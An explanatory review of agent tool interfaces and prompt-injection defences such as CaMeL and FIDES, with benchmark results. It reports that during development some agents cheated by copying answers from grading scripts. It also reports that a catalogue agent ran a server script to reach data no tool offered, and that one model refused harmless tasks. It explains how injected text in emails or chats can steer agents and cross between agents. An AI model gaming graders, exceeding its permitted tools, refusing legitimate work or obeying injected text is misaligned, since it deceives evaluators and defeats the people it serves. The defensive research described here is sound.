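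The pass rate is closer to utility as defined earlier. On TheAgentCompany, replacing the shell with the catalogue cut the pass rate from 50.6% to 24.1% for Opus 4.8 and from 47.7% to 25.3% for GPT-5.5. On APEX-Agents, it fell from 30.0% to 24.2% for Opus 4.8 and from 28.3% to 23.3% for GPT-5.5.

The catalogue agents also cost more. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 used 945,000 tokens per task with the catalogue, at an estimated $1.20, and 264,000 with the shell, at an estimated $0.37. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark, the shell agents used 19% to 72% fewer tokens.

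A shell gives an agent more ways to cheat, which could exaggerate the shell's lead. During development, some agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the reported runs, but any shortcut they missed would favour agents with a shell.

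### How programmatic tool calling works

Programmatic tool calling, the checkable alternative to a shell, works as follows:

1. The software presents the catalogue to the model as a set of Python functions.
2. The model writes a program that uses some of these functions and submits it as a single tool call.
3. A restricted runtime executes the program. When the program calls a catalogue function, the runtime passes the request to software outside, which can check it, carry it out and return the result.
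4. The program stores the result in a variable. The model sees only what the program prints.
5. The model reads the printed output and either writes another program or gives its final answer.

To find the résumés that mention a particular skill, the model might write this:

```
matches = []
for file in owncloud_list_directory("/resumes"):
    text = owncloud_read_pdf(file)
    if "Kubernetes" in text:
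        matches.append(file)
print(matches)
```

Reading 40 résumés of 2,000 tokens each through direct calls adds 80,000 tokens to the model's context, and the software resends them at each later step. The program prints only a short list of file names. However, if the task requires judging each candidate, the model still has to print and read the résumés.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, measured how much programs can help compared with direct calls when there is a lot of data. They kept the task instructions the same while increasing the data about eightfold. The share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% to 42% with direct calls but stayed above 90% with programs. This is close to a best case for programs, because the researchers designed the tasks to suit them.

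The idea of acting through code predates these restricted runtimes. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a version of GPT-4 solved 74% of 82 tasks when it wrote Python and 52% when it requested tools in JSON, a structured text format. Their method, CodeAct, let the agent use existing Python packages, which gave it much more freedom than a fixed catalogue would.

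### What programmatic tool calling cost

Programs helped Mak and colleagues' agents much less. The next table shows how many percentage points these agents trailed the shell agents by, and how many tokens each group used per task.

| Benchmark | Model | Loss in score | Loss in pass rate | Tokens, programmatic | Tokens, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 406,000 | 264,000 |
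| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 22.0 | 23.6 | 242,000 | 377,000 |
| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 337,000 | 215,000 |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 256,000 | 176,000 |

In all four cases, agents used fewer tokens when they wrote programs to call the catalogue's tools than when they called the same tools directly. The score rose in only one case, by 8.0 points for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. The agents combined few calls, typically about two per program.

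On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of programmatic calls reported success, compared with 93.3% of direct calls and 92.1% of shell calls. Each programmatic call is a whole program, so an unanticipated error in one step can make the entire call fail. Mak and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble coordinating several tools and handling failures partway through.

These failures probably explain only part of the loss. On APEX-Agents, 86.2% of the programs succeeded, not far below the shell's 91.1%, but the score was 7 to 8 points lower than with the shell. On TheAgentCompany, calls rarely failed for the agents that called the same functions directly, but those agents did no better overall.

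The code format itself does not seem to be the obstacle either. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models 309 requests and checked whether they called the right functions with the right arguments. Opus 4.8 was correct 84.8% of the time in both JSON and Python. GPT-5.5 was not tested, but GPT-5.4 and three versions of GPT-5.6 did better in Python than in JSON. Three older OpenAI models did far worse in Python because they wrote line breaks in a way that made longer scripts invalid. The test was easier than office work in that its functions only returned their own arguments, so the programs had no service errors to handle.

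Training may reduce the loss from a restricted interface. In the *ProgAgent* experiments, small Qwen3 models gained little from writing programs until the researchers trained them to do so. After this training, the models outperformed others trained on direct tool calls, even when both had to use direct calls.

### What the catalogue agents lacked

Adding the typed catalogue to a shell lowered the score by 0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and 0.2 on APEX-Agents, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The agents did use the typed functions, and the median number of shell calls per task on TheAgentCompany fell from 11 to 6 for Opus 4.8 and from 14 to 6 for GPT-5.5. So the typed functions did no noticeable harm, and the loss came from removing the shell. Letting agents save their own scripts did not help either, despite the gains reported for Live-SWE-agent on coding tasks.

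The catalogue agents probably lost most of the 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany because, without a shell, they could not run installed software or use parts of a service that nobody had turned into a typed function. They also could not do general computation, such as looping over records or adding up columns, but this probably explains less of the loss. Programmatic tool calling provides much of that computation, and it recovered only 3.5 points.

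None of the 60 functions can run a program. An agent with only the catalogue can save source code to a file but cannot compile or test it, so it cannot build the database or start its server. This fits the finding that the shell's lead was largest in software engineering. It also fits the most common failures Mak and colleagues found with the catalogue, which were unfinished work and problems with access or the environment.

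Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025) had earlier written typed functions for the same benchmark, but they let their agents keep a shell and Python because they considered these necessary for the tasks. They turned GitLab's whole programming interface into 1,085 functions, whereas the 60-function catalogue by Mak and colleagues has 19 for GitLab, aimed at what the tasks seemed to need.

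Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) show in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* how much of a measured loss can come from gaps in a catalogue. They tested four models on 729 tasks in ServiceNow (software for managing IT requests), GitLab and ERPNext (business software). Each model worked through a catalogue, a web browser or a shell. The researchers used popular open-source catalogues unmodified. Many tasks were impossible with these catalogues, so the researchers also reported results for the 444 tasks whose basic operations all three interfaces supported. The table gives success rates in percent.

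| Model | Catalogue, all | Browser, all | Shell, all | Catalogue, feasible | Browser, feasible | Shell, feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 51.6 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 59.9 | 76.4 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 56.8 | 72.6 | 78.3 |

The catalogue trails the shell by 35 to 40 points across all tasks, and by 15 to 22 points when the infeasible tasks are excluded. Much of the remaining gap comes from functions that are too narrow. For example, a function for creating an incident report might accept only a few of the dozens of fields that the service accepts, so a task that needs any other field will fail.

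A longer catalogue is not necessarily more complete. The ServiceNow catalogue had 83 functions, and agents using it scored 58 to 64 points below shell agents. The ERPNext catalogue had only seven, but these could create, read and update any type of record, and agents using it scored 7 to 12 points below shell agents.

Bechard and colleagues then replaced the catalogue with one function, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which sends any request to the platform. The agent had no shell and no files. Sonnet 4.6 solved 73.5% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 79.2%, both slightly more than with a shell and at much lower cost. On these tasks, the narrow functions therefore caused nearly all the loss, and being able to run programs added almost nothing.

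This result may not carry over to TheAgentCompany. Most tasks in the ServiceNow study need only a few requests to a single system, and in the ServiceNow runs with Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of the shell agent's calls were web requests. Web requests can't do some other kinds of work, such as compiling a database. A general request function would also be slow for work on hundreds of records, since the model has to make each request separately. Mak and colleagues did not test such a function, so it is unknown how much of their 22 to 25 points a better catalogue could recover.

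Such a function is also less secure than a narrow catalogue, because it can do everything that the agent's account is allowed to do. A policy can still inspect the method and path of each request, which is easier than analysing a shell command. Narrow catalogues can have security gaps too. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue agent created and ran a script on the server to get data that no function offered.

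### Why document analysis lost less

With the fixed tool catalogue, the agents scored between 40% and 45% on both benchmarks in Mak and colleagues' study. The shell raised their scores by about half on TheAgentCompany but by only 12% to 18% on APEX-Agents.

Part of the reason is that the catalogue suits the work. It came with APEX-Agents, and its functions read and edit the kinds of file that the worlds contain. Vidgen and colleagues report that 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written message. Once an agent has found the right clause in a contract, it can answer without running any software. The five interfaces differed least in corporate law, where they all scored about the same.

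The failures on APEX-Agents also tended to be ones that no interface can prevent. With all five interfaces, the agents mostly failed by leaving out something the task required, misapplying a professional rule or definition, or giving a wrong number or format. Even with a shell, they fully completed only 28% to 30% of the tasks.

The shell still helped with heavier analysis. A typical shell call on APEX-Agents contained 12 lines of code, versus two on TheAgentCompany, and about two thirds of the calls used loops or conditions. The shell's lead was larger on tasks where the catalogue agents needed many calls. Programmatic tool calling also scored higher on average than direct calls on those tasks, but each group had few tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

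### Typed functions and graphical interfaces

A graphical interface offers few kinds of action, mainly clicking and typing, but they let an agent do everything a human user can. In Bechard and colleagues' experiment, the browser agents beat the catalogue agents by 32 to 41 points across all tasks and by 16 to 19 on the feasible ones. They cost more because the model has to process a description or screenshot of each page. With Sonnet 4.6, a task cost $3.29 in the browser, $0.51 with the catalogue and $0.56 with the shell.

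The browser and shell agents had similar averages but succeeded on different tasks. On ServiceNow, the shell agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the shell agent failed. For example, the shell agent never managed to act as another user. This takes two clicks in the browser, but in the shell it depends on cookies that the agent did not copy. Given both interfaces, Opus 4.6 solved 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks, up from 79.1% with the shell alone, while Sonnet 4.6 did not improve.

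Esfandiarpoor and colleagues got the opposite result with much more complete catalogues. They tested six models on 175 tasks from TheAgentCompany. Agents that received the right typed functions for each task scored 13.8 points higher on average than agents with a text-based browser. When the agents had to search for the functions among more than 18,000, the advantage shrank to 5.4 points. GPT-5, the strongest model with the browser, gained only 4.2 points when it received the functions and 2.1 when it had to search for them. All the agents could also run code, so the experiment compares two ways of reaching a service and does not measure the loss from removing a shell.

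Whether an agent uses on-screen controls or text functions seems to matter little when both offer the same operations. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared the two, using the same model, on tasks that involved navigating through buildings and marking objects in video and 3D scans. The scores differed by at most four points, and the on-screen controls did better in two of the four sets of tasks.

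## Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes an agent follow a fixed plan. The agents in the office experiments instead chose each step after seeing the result of the last. CaMeL lowered task success by 5 to 44 percentage points across five models, and stronger models usually lost less. A 2026 adaptation lets such agents click and type on a screen, but on the first attempt they solved only 28% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the adaptation.

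### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One language model, the planner, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It never receives the tools' output. A second model, the quarantined model, has no tools and only answers questions about untrusted text. It does the job of `extract` in the bill example. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

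CaMeL also attaches a record to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it. For a calendar event, the permitted readers might be the user and the people invited. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the interpreter sets these records, so an injection cannot change them by manipulating a model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team chat and tell him when a meeting starts. The planner might write this program, adapted from an example that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*:

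```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Find Bob's email address", messages, EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

On the first line, the interpreter fetches the messages and stores them in a variable. It records their source as untrusted because other people wrote them.

On the second line, the interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which must return a value formatted as an email address. As with the December bill, an injection can change this value but cannot add a call. The address is treated as coming from the same untrusted source as the messages. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces untrusted data in the same way through a program that takes the recipient from an untrusted email.

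Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_direct_message`. In CaMeL, a policy is a short Python function that receives the arguments and their records and returns permission or a refusal with a reason. One policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. If the messaging policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses to send the message, even though the user asked for it. The request would pass if the user had typed Bob's address. With a looser policy, the interpreter sends the message to whatever address the quarantined model returned.

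### The cost on typed tools

Li and colleagues describe CaMeL's original AgentDojo result as near-zero attack success with high utility. In later tests, CaMeL was as secure but had much lower utility. In *AgentSys* (2026), GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of the legitimate tasks without a defence and 30.0% with CaMeL, while the attack success rate fell from 30.7% to zero. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted run of CaMeL's released code completed 29 of the 97 tasks and blocked all 629 attacks.

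An agent can fail under CaMeL because its plan does not work or because a policy blocks a step. Nikolaou and colleagues counted these failures separately in a run with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the plan did not do what the user wanted. Policies blocked at least 17 tasks, and probably most of the remaining 9. The run included no attacks, so every block stopped a legitimate task. It also had no undefended baseline, so some of the 22 tasks with faulty plans might have failed without CaMeL too.

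In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) switched the policies off, so their results show how much the fixed plan alone reduces task success. They studied teams in which one agent delegates work to specialised agents, each running CaMeL. The teams were tested on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with the tools divided among the team, and on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial equipment maintenance. Dividing the AgentDojo tools hardly changed the scores by itself. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

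| Model | AssetOpsBench, ordinary | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, ordinary | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Fable 5 scored low on AgentDojo because it often refused harmless tasks. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. GPT-5.5's 5-point loss on AssetOpsBench could be due to chance, but its 13-point loss on the AgentDojo tasks probably is not. Flash-Lite lost only 14 points on the AgentDojo tasks because its starting score was already low.

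Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can only follow paths that its planner included in advance, so it can't add a call when a result shows that it needs one, as an ordinary agent can. In some runs, a specialised agent had no data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program that called it continued with the wrong data.

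The planner also has to write code to parse tool results it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the return format to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had needed to do. An ordinary agent doesn't need these descriptions because it sees each result before it acts on it.

How much CaMeL improved security depended on the model. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. Attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded even without CaMeL, so it lost 13 points of task success with no measurable gain in protection on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks in larger tests have succeeded against every frontier model included.

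The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The first agent put untrusted text into its instructions to a second, whose planner then treated the text as coming from its user. A stricter version of CaMeL passes such text through a separate channel that planners cannot read. This version stopped every attack, but its task completion rate was on average 3 percentage points lower on AssetOpsBench and 9 points lower on the AgentDojo tasks.

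### A fixed plan that beat a reactive agent

An agent with a fixed plan can complete more tasks than one that plans as it goes. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, an agent that writes a complete program for each task on a website. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, a benchmark of simulated websites. An agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the last completed 66.7% with a browser and programming interfaces, and 55.1% with only a browser.

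To make planning possible, the researchers built a typed catalogue of each website's operations by hand. They started from the site's own programming interface and wrote browser scripts for operations it lacked. They also added rules missing from the sites' documentation. For example, the shopping site's documentation says that choosing product options is not required, but adding a shirt to the basket fails unless the agent specifies a size and colour.

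Baya's planner tests its program against simulated responses before running it on the live site. If the live run fails, the planner receives a limited error report and tries to repair the code. The report excludes website content because that content could carry an injection.

The tasks suited this approach. An earlier analysis of the original WebArena found that a program could do 81% of the tasks without calling a model while it ran. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text, but the planner could still know every step in advance.

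Baya's 11-point lead over the better-equipped reactive agent may come as much from the documentation, testing and repairs as from the fixed plan, so a reactive agent with the same help might do equally well. Baya also took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the reactive agent it beat. Still, the result suggests that fixed plans need not reduce utility when the catalogue is complete and the tasks are predictable.

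### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Planning ahead is much harder for an agent that uses a graphical interface, because the result of `click(x, y)` depends on what is at that point on the screen, and the planner has no access to the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting as CaMeL-NOVA. Its quarantined model is a vision model that describes screenshots and finds buttons. They left out CaMeL's policies because a click on its own has no meaning that a policy could check.

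The planner has to write a branch for every state it expects the screen to be in. In one task, the user asks the agent to browse "the natural products database". The request does not say whether a browser is open or which website it is showing. A shortened version of the plan that GPT-5 wrote looks like this:

```
summary = summarize_screenshot_content("What is on the screen?")
on_website = verify_hypothesis(summary, "A website is open")
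on_desktop = verify_hypothesis(summary, "Only the desktop is visible")
if on_website.status == "OK":
    (look for the site's own search box)
elif on_desktop.status == "OK":
    (find the browser's icon and click it)
else:
    (type a search into the address bar)
```

The function `verify_hypothesis` selects the branch. It gives a quarantined language model a fixed instruction to compare the description of the screen with the planner's prediction. The model returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The planner receives no information about which branch ran. An attacker who fools the vision model can still move the agent from one prewritten branch to another.

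Foerster and colleagues instructed the planner to observe the screen, verify a prediction and then act, repeating this pattern throughout the plan. Even dismissing a cookie notice takes dozens of lines of code. GPT-5's plan tries four descriptions of the button, searching first the screenshot and then the page's underlying structure, and checks whether each click worked. CaMeL's Python cannot leave a loop early, so after a success the plan runs a command that does nothing on each remaining pass.

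The researchers compared these plans with ones that CaMeL generated for AgentDojo and with a simpler version for computer use, which lacked `verify_hypothesis` and had only general instructions. The table shows averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, simple version | Computer use, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

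About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt. Most branches in these plans depend on what the screen shows or whether an action worked. Only 9% depend solely on values inside the program, such as a loop counter, compared with 79% on AgentDojo.

On 60 tasks with the same vision model, CaMeL-NOVA, which writes longer plans, solved 25 on the first attempt, while the simple version solved 4. The simple version could do short tasks such as changing a font size, but a single error usually made it fail longer ones. CaMeL-NOVA added both the check and the detailed instructions, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

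### The OSWorld scores

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improved smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures compare several attempts at each task with CaMeL-NOVA to a single attempt by the ordinary agent.

The 57% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers first ran three models as ordinary agents, with one attempt of at most 15 steps per task. CaMeL-NOVA then attempted the tasks each model had solved, with that model reading the screen. The table shows how many it solved again.

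| Model reading the screen | Solved as an ordinary agent | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS (7 billion parameters) | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA (32 billion parameters) | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 37 (48.7%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 57 (52.3%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The ordinary Claude agent solved 109 (32%) of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically. CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of those 109 on the first attempt (9% of the 339) and 62 within five attempts (18%). Its score with Claude on all 339 tasks could be higher, because nobody ran it on the 230 tasks that the ordinary agent failed.

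Using only tasks that Claude had solved makes the comparison unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, because the ordinary agent scores 100% by construction, although it would probably fail some of those tasks if it tried again. However, the 15-step limit favors CaMeL-NOVA, because it lowered Claude's score. Claude's published OSWorld score with 50 steps is 58.1%, compared with 37.7% in this experiment (both figures include tasks that count as solved automatically).

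The 19% gain is for UI-TARS, the only model the researchers ran with CaMeL-NOVA on the whole benchmark. OSWorld counts 30 tasks as solved by default because it cannot check them, so the table shows scores with and without those tasks.

| | UI-TARS alone, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 checkable tasks | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) |
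| All 369 tasks | 90 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 (29.0%) |

The rise from 24.4% to 29.0% is 4.6 percentage points, or 19% of the original score. With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA scored slightly lower than UI-TARS alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody tested UI-TARS alone with three attempts, which would have raised its score too.

A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

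1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would therefore score 67% with five independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since an agent tends to fail the same task in the same way, but the score still rises steeply. To benefit, a user would need to know which attempt had worked, and the failed attempts might already have sent an email or deleted a file.

Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that scores from several attempts are an upper limit, reached only if something always picks the successful attempt. They suggest generating several plans in parallel and selecting the best, but they did not build a selector. The plans can be generated in parallel because CaMeL writes them without seeing earlier failures. The one-attempt scores are a better guide for someone who wants a task done once.

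CaMeL-NOVA used 1.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. The researchers also adapted FIDES, a planner by Costa and colleagues that calls the planning model again at every step but hides most of the data from it. The adapted version solved 20 of UI-TARS's 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five attempts. These results were similar to CaMeL-NOVA's, but it used about 30 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

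### Weak and strong models under a forced plan

Taken at face value, the headline figures suggest that a forced plan helps weak models and holds back strong ones. A plausible reason is that an ordinary computer-use agent reads the screen and decides what to do next, whereas CaMeL-NOVA leaves those decisions to a separate planner. For UI-TARS, that replaces a small model's judgement with a frontier model's, apparently that of GPT-5, which the researchers name as the planner in their cost figures. Claude already made good decisions, so it gains less from the planner and loses the chance to notice a mistake on the screen and correct it.

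The choice of vision model seems to matter little once another model makes the plan. On UI-TARS's 60 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA solved 25 on the first attempt with UI-TARS reading the screen, 22 with OpenCUA and 23 with Claude, even though the three models perform very differently as ordinary agents.

Changing the planner mattered more, at least over several attempts. GPT-5's plans solved 12 of 17 tasks, Grok-4's solved 10, and those of seven other models solved between 4 and 6, with UI-TARS reading the screen and five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, GPT-5 solved only 3 tasks, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro's 5, but Gemini's plans were so alike that further attempts added only one task. For the natural products task, Gemini's plan had few fallbacks and tended to leave the open website to search for other databases.

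No experiment gave UI-TARS a strong planner that could see the screen. Such a test would separate the benefit of better decisions from the harm of making them in advance. The claim that Claude's performance drops because it can no longer correct itself is also untested. CaMeL-NOVA completed a smaller share of the 109 tasks Claude had solved than of the 60 UI-TARS had solved, but Claude's 109 probably include harder ones. On UI-TARS's 60, CaMeL-NOVA did as well with Claude as with the smaller models.

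Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their agents used the same model with and without CaMeL, so a weak model had to write its own plans. On AssetOpsBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 44 points and GPT-5.5 lost 5. Weaker models did not always lose more, since Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 there, but the results give no sign that fixed plans suit weak models. UI-TARS most likely gained because a much stronger model planned for it.

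Better planners should therefore reduce the loss on tasks with predictable steps. They cannot help when the user asks the agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever the email says. CaMeL solved none of Li and colleagues' tasks that require replanning.

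## Labels that follow data through the agent

Information-flow control limits an agent's actions according to what it has read. The agent can choose each step as it goes, whereas a fixed plan protects it by settling its actions before it reads anything. The software labels every piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each action. FIDES, a planner Costa and colleagues built on this principle, had an AgentDojo completion rate 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's when both used GPT-4o, and 23 points lower when both used the stronger model o1. Most of the loss with o1 came in the two settings where the agent often has to read untrusted data before it can decide what to do.

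### Labels, the combining rule and the check

FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Cara may read a text that draws on both:

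readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

This rule is restrictive for language models because any word in a model's context could influence any word of its output. The software therefore gives each output the combined label of everything in the context.

Before the software runs a tool, it compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it decided to do so in a trusted context. The second lets the agent send data only to people allowed to read it. The second rule limits what the agent can leak if an injection hijacks it, but doesn't prevent the hijacking.

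The policies in their AgentDojo tests combine these rules differently for different tools. Sending money requires a trusted context. The agent can send an email if either rule allows it, but it can add people to a calendar event only if both do.

### How one email taints a whole task

Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails, send Alice a summary, and then book a meeting with Bob on Friday at 3pm. One of the emails comes from a stranger. The policy lets the agent send messages and book meetings only when its context is trusted.

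| Step | Context when the agent chooses the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(number=3)` | Trusted | Allowed |
| `send_message(to="Alice", message=summary)` | Untrusted | Blocked |
| `set_event(date="Friday", time="3pm", participants=["Bob"])` | Untrusted | Blocked |

The stranger's email makes the whole context untrusted, and the agent can't make it trusted again. The software blocks the message to Alice even if the email is harmless. It also blocks the meeting, although the date, the time and Bob's name came from the user. The software can't determine whether the email influenced the model's decision to book it. If the agent had booked the meeting before reading the email, the software would have allowed it.

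Security researchers call this label creep. The labels only ever get stricter, so the longer an agent works, the less it may do.

### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

FIDES reduces label creep by keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context. For the same request, its agent could make these calls:

```
emails  = read_emails(number=3)
summary = query_llm("Summarise these emails", emails)
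send_message(to="Alice", message=summary)
set_event(date="Friday", time="3pm", participants=["Bob"])
```

When `read_emails` returns, the software checks each field's label. It stores untrusted fields in hidden variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. Trusted fields stay visible, so the model might still see when an email arrived.

The planning model then calls a quarantined model to summarise the emails. The summary is untrusted too, so the software puts it in another variable. The planning model passes that variable to `send_message` without reading its contents. The software allows the call because the decision to send the message came from a trusted context. An injection in the stranger's email could still make the summary wrong or empty.

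Unlike CaMeL, FIDES calls its planning model again after every step, and the model can open a hidden variable if it needs to. The context then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later actions.

Sometimes the planning model needs only a small piece of information. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event when one of the emails requests a meeting, the model must know whether such a request exists. FIDES can handle this as follows:

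1. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
2. It opens the answer.
3. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into a new hidden variable.
4. It passes that variable to `set_event`.

A yes or no carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction. FIDES can therefore record an answer's type in its label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. An answer from a short fixed list can carry more information than a yes or no but less than free text. An attacker could still get an unwanted meeting scheduled by making the quarantined model answer yes.

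Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks don't need them. The scores below therefore don't include any benefit restricted answers would have had on the tasks that need them.

The formal guarantee covers direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. If the agent books a meeting only when a secret email mentions a merger, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the email. Preventing this would mean forbidding nearly all visible actions once the agent had read a secret.

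### Three classes of task

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the data contained. Forwarding three emails to a colleague is an example. Some data-independent tasks also need a model to process text along the way, such as summarising the emails before forwarding them. In a data-dependent task, the right calls depend on what the agent reads, as with the possible meeting request.

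The researchers sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. The table shows the percentage of each setting's tasks in each class.

| Class | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data independent | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data independent, with text extraction | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

About a fifth of all the tasks are data dependent. A fixed plan can still solve those whose branches the planner can foresee.

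### What FIDES lost on AgentDojo

The next table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o agents completed when there were no attacks, averaged over five runs. "Bare label checks" means an ordinary agent that stops at policy violations but has no hidden variables.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
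| Bare label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| Full FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The paper reports an 8% gain over label checks alone. Compared with no protection, however, FIDES lowers task success by 16 points in workspace, 29 in travel, and 46 in both banking and Slack. The average loss is 34 points if the four settings are weighted equally and 30 if all tasks are.

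Most of that loss came from hiding the data, which lowered the average by 24 points before the software enforced any rule. Enforcing the policy lowered it by another 11. GPT-4o often failed to use the quarantined model when it should have, or confused variable names. In one Slack task, it needlessly asked for a list of channels that the user had already named, which made its context untrusted.

The difference is clearest in the travel tasks. Label checks alone did not reduce task success there, because many of them use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks. FIDES lost 29 points in the same setting because GPT-4o handled the hidden variables badly.

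With o1, hiding the data reduced task success by only 6 points on average, down from 24. Enforcing the policy reduced it by 17 points, up from 11, presumably because o1 got further with tasks that the policy then blocked. The total loss fell from 34 points to 23. The table compares the loss in each setting with the share of tasks that are data dependent.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
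|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-dependent tasks, % | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| Loss with GPT-4o, points | 16.0 | 29.0 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Loss with o1, points | 5.5 | 14.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 |

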